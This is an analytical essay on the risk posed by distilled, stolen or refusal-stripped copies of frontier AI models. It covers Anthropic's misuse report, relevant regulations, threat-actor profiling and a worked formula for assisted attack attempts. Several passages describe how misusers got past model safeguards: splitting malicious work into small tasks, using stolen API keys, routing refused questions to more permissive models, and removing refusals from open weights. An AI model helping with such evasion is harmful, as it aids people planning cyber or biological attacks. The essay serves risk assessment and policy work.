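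Neither Anthropic's report nor *Beyond the Binary* describes a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred. The five biological cases in Anthropic's report all involve working scientists and models with safeguards, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

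Two of the cases involve research that could make a virus more dangerous. In one, virologists sought help with a grant application to study, at a military institute, mutations that make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or evade the immune system. In the other, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks but also produces knowledge and materials that someone could use in a weapon. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain states evade its controls, and says they do not show that a biological attack is imminent.

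In the report's closest case to a weapon in use, a group in northern Yemen wrote guidance software with Claude. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. It was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres.

The people involved in these cases already had training, colleagues and equipment, and used AI to work faster. None of the cases fits the threat developers often worry about, in which a novice uses an unguarded model to make a known biological weapon.

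### Why misusers chose a guarded model

Misusers probably used Claude instead of open models partly because Claude was more capable. When Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran simulated targeting and weapons tasks, the open models it tested typically scored between Sonnet and the Mythos class. Switching to an open model would therefore have meant using a less capable model for someone with access to the best Opus model, but not for the misusers who were content with Haiku or Sonnet.

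Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, at the very end of the period that Anthropic's report covers. Most of the hackers in the report could not have chosen it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would choose now.

Large open models are also hard to run. The German news site KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3, while a good gaming computer has perhaps 16 to 32 gigabytes of graphics memory. The 217-gigabyte version must be heavily compressed, because the model's roughly 700 billion parameters would fill about 700 gigabytes at one byte each, and compression can make a model less capable. Someone misusing a model can rent larger machines, but that costs money and creates a customer record with another company.

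Some of these people, by contrast, used Claude for free. The hacktivist worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys once they had broken in. A stolen key also helps hide the thief, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. An open model offers more privacy, but thieves with a steady supply of keys may not feel they need it.

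Perhaps the simplest explanation is that safeguards often fail to stop the work, and someone who gets most of what they want from a guarded model has little reason to set up an unguarded one. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian developer of spying tools, but refused less consistently when the same person split the work into smaller tasks. It stayed in character in nearly all the dating-app conversations Anthropic sampled.

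The biological cases show what can happen when safeguards work. The virologists reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. When Claude kept refusing their requests, the platform's developer arranged for sensitive questions to go to more permissive models from other companies, which may have had some safeguards of their own. The bird flu researcher stayed with Claude but had to use two of its weakest models, which Anthropic thinks provided little more than clerical help. It would therefore be wrong to assume that users who meet a refusal all give up or all find a substitute.

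All these explanations concern people Anthropic caught, and Anthropic can catch only people who use Claude. Suppose 1,000 criminals use AI, 900 with open models on their own computers and 100 with Claude, and Anthropic detects half of the Claude users. Its report would describe 50 criminals, all Claude users. If 900 used Claude and 100 used open models, it would describe 450, again all Claude users. The same limit applies to the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These bans show that many people try to misuse Claude, but not what share of all AI misusers they make up.

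### What a lack of reports can show

When someone runs a model on a private computer, no provider sees the requests. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle even to track how far open models have spread. People were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than 3 million times a month, and each download could be copied any number of times. Investigators may recover malicious code after an attack, but they usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

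Some misuse is discovered because offenders make mistakes, police seize computers, and people who run a local model may also use a monitored one. Anthropic learned of the local models in Mali and China only because both users also relied on Claude.

A small calculation shows how much a lack of reports should count. Let d be the chance that one serious misuse of a private copy leads to a public report that identifies the kind of model, and let n be the number of such misuses. If cases come to light independently, the chance of seeing no reports at all is

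(1 − d)ⁿ.

Suppose each misuse has a 2 percent chance of being reported. The chance of seeing no reports is about 90 percent if 5 misuses have occurred and about 36 percent if 50 have. Someone who initially thought the two numbers equally likely should, after seeing no reports, put the chance of the lower one at about 71 percent. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence for the lower number. If a kind of harm were reported half the time, the chance of seeing no reports after 5 cases would be only 3 percent, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that fewer than 5 had occurred.

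The value of d therefore matters a great deal, and it differs between harms. Spies try to keep a theft secret for years, and a fraud victim may never learn that a machine wrote the messages. If a payment system or a power grid collapsed, it would be obvious at once, though investigators might need months to work out whether AI had played a part.

Lambert, who writes about open models, has argued that the lack of reported misuse should be taken seriously. In early autumn he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made people fear Claude Mythos Preview, yet more than a month after its weights were released, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Some commentators had predicted a disaster if criminals got such a model, and he thought events were proving them wrong. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

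By 30 October he was less confident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he described a rush of critical software flaws and a rise in reported hacks. He largely stood by his earlier view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He also gave a reason a capable model may not quickly lead to harm. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page and then profit from the stolen files.

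Özcan and colleagues took the opposite view, warning that the absence of catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". They argued that models were improving quickly and that a government that waited for clear proof of harm might act too late. Taken literally, the warning goes too far, because the absence of catastrophic misuse is some evidence of safety for models that people have already had time to misuse, though it is much weaker evidence for a more capable model released last month.

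Lambert's argument is strongest against the prediction of sudden, visible disaster, because GLM-5.3's weights had been public for three months by the end of November and widespread destruction of computer systems would have been hard to miss. It is weak for espionage, surveillance and fraud, which could already have caused considerable damage without anyone connecting it to an open model. It is weakest for biological weapons, because a group might need years to make one and could use a private copy throughout without outsiders noticing.

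## What a threat model has to include

Records of misuse are too patchy for developers to judge the danger of copies by counting past cases, so they have to break the danger into parts and estimate each one. Governments have explained in some detail how developers should assess their models, and researchers have proposed more exact methods. This guidance and research cover theft fairly well, modified copies less well, and distillation hardly at all.

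### What official texts ask for

Two voluntary documents and two American state laws set out most of what Western governments expect.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Theft of weights | Copying through outputs | Modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | Assess likely thieves, including insiders | Protect against extraction attacks | Test the model without its safeguards |
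| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Keep the risk acceptable, with an exemption for weaker models | No separate commitment | Anyone who changes a model significantly takes on a provider's duties |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights | No provision | No specific duty for copies that outsiders modify |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Clause removed before it could take effect | A developer may argue that someone else is responsible |

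NIST AI 800-1, a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, comes closest to a full threat model. It advises developers to consider how many malicious actors there may be, what motivates them and which tools they already have. If a model is safe only as long as it stays secret, the guideline advises developers to deal with the risk of unauthorised access before building it, and to adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. It also advises testers to find out how much access an attacker would need, from an ordinary API account to the model's weights.

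A developer that did all this would know a lot about what a thief could do with its model, but less about what someone could do with a distilled student, whose abilities differ from the teacher's. The guideline mentions extraction attacks as a threat to guard against, but none of its main practices is to estimate what a successful attacker would obtain.

In Europe, the AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to comply, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to keep the risk from theft and unauthorised release at an acceptable level and to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders.

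The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes some sense, since attackers have little reason to steal a model when they can download a better one. But each strong open release, including one distilled from a closed model, can lower the security expected of other developers under the Code. The exemption is also hard to apply to a model that is less capable overall than the best open model but better at virology.

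The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that under EU rules, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's legal duties. Cheaply removing a model's refusals probably would not count as a significant change, and even if it did, it would be difficult to hold an anonymous uploader to those duties.

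*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law concentrates on the largest developers at the frontier, but it includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. Many unsafeguarded copies would fit that description.

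### The clause that New York dropped

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed, in June 2025, went further. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and models distilled from them with more than $5 million worth of computing. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

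An amendment removed that clause before it could apply to anyone. The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that it removed the distillation provision and left computing power as the test of a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

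A student model now counts only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations, and a capable one may fall well short. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. One that uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs

6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

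about a twentieth of the threshold. The computation that went into the teacher doesn't appear in this sum, although the student benefits from it. Someone who strips the refusals from a much larger open model probably escapes the law too, because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used that much computing power, or intends to.

The loss of the clause may matter less than it seems. The clause would not have covered cheap copies such as Alpaca, and a regulator would first have had to prove that a company had distilled its model. Companies that use false identities to get access to a teacher model are unlikely to disclose the distillation. Still, the clause would have given the state a reason to ask companies about distillation.

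In the text published by the New York State Senate, the law also lets a developer disregard the risk from information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't excuse its model's dangerous answers by pointing out that an open model gives the same ones. This is stricter than the frameworks that treat a release as less risky if a rival has already released a similar model.

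The rules on reporting incidents are weaker. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. If someone steals a model in March and it is first used in a harmful attack in October, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until October. The information would have been most useful to defenders during the seven months in between.

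### Describing the attacker

An instruction to "assess likely attackers" leaves the level of detail open. Some developers specify an attacker's education, budget and deadline, while others write only "terrorists". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four levels and the others have five, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. A developer would choose the relevant profiles and write them down before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see its results.

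The chosen profile affects how a developer should test a model. One of the paper's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has less than $1,000 and can spend several months on the project. The graduate already knows the science, so the test should measure whether the model helps with planning. Another example is a group of five criminals with at least $50,000 who want to be paid within a week. They know less about their target, so the test should measure how much the model speeds up their research. A developer that described both as "moderately capable" might run the same test for each.

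Estimates of marginal risk are also hard to compare when they assume different attackers. If one laboratory assumes a novice with five attempts and another assumes an expert with a hundred, they are measuring added risk from different baselines, and nobody can tell from the scores which model adds more risk.

For copied models, the most useful part of the taxonomy is its scale of skill with AI. People at the first level can only use existing services. Those at the second can run a model on machines they control, those at the third can build larger systems around a model, and those at the fourth can change its weights. Training a student model or removing refusals requires fourth-level skill, but using the result requires only second-level skill, or first-level skill if another company offers the copy as a service.

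The first two levels are easy to confuse, even in the paper's own example. The paper describes the microbiology graduate as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the first level, but assigns the graduate to the second. That mistake would hardly matter in a test of a closed model, but in a threat model of copies, the level determines whether the graduate can use a downloaded model.

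A threat model also has to separate the cost of making a copied model from the cost of running it. The taxonomy draws on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. On such budgets, most terrorists could not afford to distil a frontier model or retrain one as thoroughly as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss. But a copier may already have paid for that work for commercial reasons, in which case the terrorist pays only to run the result.

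Each profile in the taxonomy describes a single actor, so a threat model for copies needs at least two linked profiles, one for the copier and one for the misuser. A single profile covering both would give the misuser an implausible budget or the copier an implausible motive.

### The society that receives the model

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 has developers judge an open release on four dimensions: where people will deploy the model, who might cause harm with it, what the model can do after hostile modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed society's ability to withstand the harm.

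The dimensions have no units, so they can help organise a judgement but can't be used to calculate one. They show that the same model can be acceptable at one time and dangerous at another. A model that finds flaws in hospital software does less damage if hospitals have already repaired them. But published weights become available everywhere at once. A developer might reasonably judge that large banks are ready for its model, but it can't keep the weights from someone who attacks a small clinic in a country with few security experts.

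The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage access, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, only hosting sites, other companies and the public can still respond. Under the framework, developers should also test again whenever they materially change the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the manner of release, which would catch some dangers that an earlier assessment missed.

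The framework mentions distillation only as something a later user might do to an open model. It doesn't cover whether a developer distilled its own model from one with safeguards, or whether another company's safeguards kept some dangerous skill out of the distillation data. Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind the framework, is among the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, so the omission serves its interests, though the framework is about what happens after release.

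### Ten elements

A threat model that covers copies needs the following estimates. Some come from the official texts and the two research proposals, and others from how copying differs from ordinary misuse.

| Element | What the developer has to estimate | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | Who could make a copy, and whether they would publish it | Known campaigns; each company's record of open releases |
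| Misuser | How many people would use it for harm, and what they already know | Attempts at misuse on guarded services |
| Route | Whether the copy comes from outputs, theft, an open release or independent work | Security tests; monitoring of traffic |
| Ability retained | How much of the dangerous skill the copy has | Students trained on the developer's own outputs, then trained further |
| Safeguards surviving | How often the copy refuses, as published and after modification | Tests of the copy itself |
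| Skill and computing power | What share of misusers could run the copy | Trials with people of ordinary skill; prices of rented computers |
| Lag | How many months pass before the copy appears | Comparisons of open and closed models in the relevant field |
| Irreversibility | How long the copy stays in use after someone finds a problem | Downloads and re-uploads; rented services that offer it |
| Defenders' preparation | What defenders can repair before and after the copy appears | Records of how quickly organisations install fixes |
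| Developer's share | How much later the copy would have appeared without the developer's model | Estimates of what distillation contributed |

These estimates depend on one another. A larger student model may retain more ability but need more expensive machines, so fewer people can run it. If a company then offers it as a cheap online service, users no longer need their own machines, but the company can monitor them and may add safeguards.

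A developer won't have good evidence for every row, but it can learn more about some rows than anyone else. Only the company that runs a closed model can lawfully train student models on all of the model's hidden reasoning, and only that company sees who tries to misuse the service. The Concordia AI framework suggests using abuse of closed services to infer what people may be doing with comparable open models. This is a reasonable starting point, although people who avoid monitored services may have different aims from those who use them.

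Of the elements in a threat model, a developer is most likely to leave defenders' preparation to others. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made society's resilience one of four main areas of safety research because prevention had proved insufficient. Its examples include faster repair of software flaws and the screening of DNA orders. Both would limit the damage from a copied model regardless of who made the copy.

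### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a month try to get a model's help with an attack. The closed model's safeguards stop 98 percent of them. After six months, somebody publishes an equally capable copy without working safeguards, and half of the people who want such help can run it. The developer wants to know how many attempts will have received a model's help after two years.

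Let N be the number of attempts a month, s the share that gets past the closed model's safeguards, a the share of actors able to run the copy, T the period in months and L the lag. For T greater than L,

assisted attempts = N[sT + a(1 − s)(T − L)].

The term sT counts the people who get help from the closed model throughout the period. The other term counts those whom the closed model refuses but who can run the copy, and it starts only when the copy appears. With the numbers above, the total is

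100 × [0.02 × 24 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 18] = 100 × (0.48 + 8.82) = 930.

Without the copy it would be 48. For the first six months, two attempts a month receive help. From then on, 51 do.

Not every assisted attempt causes harm, since many would fail at a later step. The formula also assumes that everyone who can run the copy does so, which probably makes the total too high. It further assumes that the number of attempts stays the same after people learn that an unguarded model is available, which may make the total too low.

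| Change to the example | Assisted attempts in two years |
|---|---|
| None | 930 |
| No copy ever appears | 48 |
| Half as many people get past the safeguards | 915 |
| The copy takes nine months to appear | 783 |
| Only 5 percent of actors can run the copy | 136 |
| Defenders finish their repairs after 12 months | 318 |

Halving s prevents only 15 assisted attempts over two years. The better safeguards stop one more person a month, or 24 in total, but 18 of them are refused after the sixth month, when the copy is available, and half of those 18 use it instead. Lengthening the lag by three months prevents 147 assisted attempts, because each month without the copy prevents 49.

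This ranking depends on how many people can run the copy. If only 5 percent can, halving s saves about 23 attempts and the longer lag saves about 15. The two measures save the same number when a is about 8 percent. A developer that expects copies to stay hard to run should therefore put more effort into its own safeguards. If it expects cheap hosted versions within weeks, it has more reason to protect its outputs and weights.

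The total also depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws that the model can exploit. If they need 12 months, after which neither the original nor the copy is useful for this attack, T is 12 and the total falls to 318. A longer lag still prevents 147 attempts, but that is now almost half of the total, compared with about a sixth before. If the copy took a full year to appear, it would be too late to help any attacker, and only the 24 attempts assisted by the closed model would remain. Lag and repair are much more effective together than either is alone, at least for software. T stays long for a threat with no comparable repair, such as a new pathogen.

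Irreversibility also affects only part of the total. If the developer found and fixed all the closed model's remaining weaknesses in the tenth month, the 48 attempts would drop to 20. The developer could not do the same for the 882 attempts that involve the copy.

The formula treats the copy as equal to the original. If the copy could help with only 60 percent of the attempts the original could, its figure would fall from 882 to 529 and the total to 577. A more careful threat model would use separate figures for each type of attack.

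### How much belongs to the original developer

The example doesn't yet distinguish a distilled copy from a model that a rival built independently. Suppose the rival would have needed nine months to reach the same ability without distillation, and training on the closed model's outputs cut this to six. Of the 930 assisted attempts, the closed model helped with 48 directly, and distillation added 147 by bringing the copy forward three months. The other 735 would have happened anyway, with a model that the rival had built alone.

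On these assumptions, the original developer's model contributed to 195 of the 930, or about a fifth. Counting only misuse of the developer's own service would give 48 and miss three-quarters of that contribution, while blaming the developer for every attempt involving the copy would overstate it almost fivefold.

The hardest input to find is when a model as capable as the copy would have appeared without distillation. Outside tests of open models measured a lag that already reflects any distillation that took place, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the lag without it. If Anthropic's new defences work as well as it says, the lag may grow over the next year, though a shortage of chips could have the same effect.

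Several companies may also be copying at once. The lag depends on when the first adequate copy appears, so stopping one copier extends it only until another succeeds. If a second company would have published a similar student one month later, stopping the first would prevent 49 attempts rather than 147. A developer that bans one distiller's accounts should therefore be cautious about claiming to have prevented all the misuse that the distiller's model might have caused.

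Causal shares of this kind don't determine who is to blame. The 147 attempts would not have happened unless the original developer had sold access to its model and the copier had distilled it and published the weights. Each can be a cause of all 147, so their shares need not add up to 100 percent. The misusers, who chose to attack someone, are also a cause.

The law has not settled the matter either. New York's act allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor caused an alleged harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor and legislators agreed when she signed the original bill that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated outsider could explain the limits of what it knew. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through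 many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. The Concordia AI framework leaves the question open.

### Whether a developer can answer for other people's models

Developers may object that none of this is their job. A company can't inspect a rival's training data, decide when the rival publishes or add safeguards to the rival's model. If courts or regulators held the teacher model's developer liable for every distilled copy, they might also reward copying, because the copier would gain a cheap model without the liability.

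The objection is sound as a point about blame, but planning normally includes forecasting what others will do. A company that builds a dam has to consider earthquakes, though it doesn't cause them. An AI developer decides how much of a model's reasoning to show customers, how well to guard its weights, when to release it, and how much notice to give people who maintain important software. Each of those decisions affects when a copy appears or how much harm it can do.

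A developer can keep the two purposes apart by publishing two figures. In the example, hospitals and governments need the figure of 930, because they have to prepare for all the attempts, largely regardless of where the model came from. The figure of 195 is for judging the developer's own decisions. Publishing only 195 would mislead defenders about how much time they have, and a developer that published only 930 might conclude that nothing it does makes much difference.

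A developer can understate the smaller figure by assuming that rivals would soon have caught up anyway. Readers should ask how the developer chose the catch-up date and whether it uses the same date elsewhere. A developer that tells investors it is two years ahead of its competitors can't plausibly tell regulators that those competitors would have matched its model in a month.

### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

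A more serious objection is that nobody knows the inputs. If *a* could be from 5 to 50 percent and the lag from 4 to 12 months, the total in the example ranges from 107 to 1,028. The number of attempts and the share that gets past the safeguards are also uncertain. An estimate that varies tenfold can't show whether a model is safe to release, and a company that published a single number from the middle of the range would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have.

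Across the whole range, though, an assessment that covered only the developer's own service would miss more than half of the assisted attempts. Even in the most favourable case, with few people able to run the copy and a lag of a year, the copy accounts for 59 of the 107. This conclusion would not hold if a were close to zero, so a developer that wants to leave copies out should explain why hardly anyone could run them.

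The calculation can also help a developer choose between two measures without knowing exactly how well either works. When half of the actors can run the copy, halving s prevents as many attempts as about nine extra days of lag. Better protection against distillation would therefore prevent more attempts than halving s, whether it added one month of lag or six. When only 5 percent can run the copy, it would have to add almost five months to match halving s, and few people would be confident that protecting outputs could achieve that. The developer would still have to compare the costs of the two measures.

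This also shows that the uncertainty about *a* is worth reducing first. Researchers could estimate it fairly cheaply by asking people with different levels of skill to set up a large open model and use it for a harmless task of similar difficulty. They could repeat the trial whenever a smaller version or a new hosting service appeared. Measuring how much distillation contributes to the lag is much harder.

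Developers need to check their forecasts to improve them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft recommends that they compare earlier risk assessments with what happened after similar models came into use. To check its forecasts about copied models, a company could record before each release when it expects an open model to match its own in hacking and in biology, then publish the actual dates. Outsiders would soon see whether its estimates tended to favour release. If the company also published its inputs, except those that would help an attacker, outsiders could redo the calculation with their own figures.
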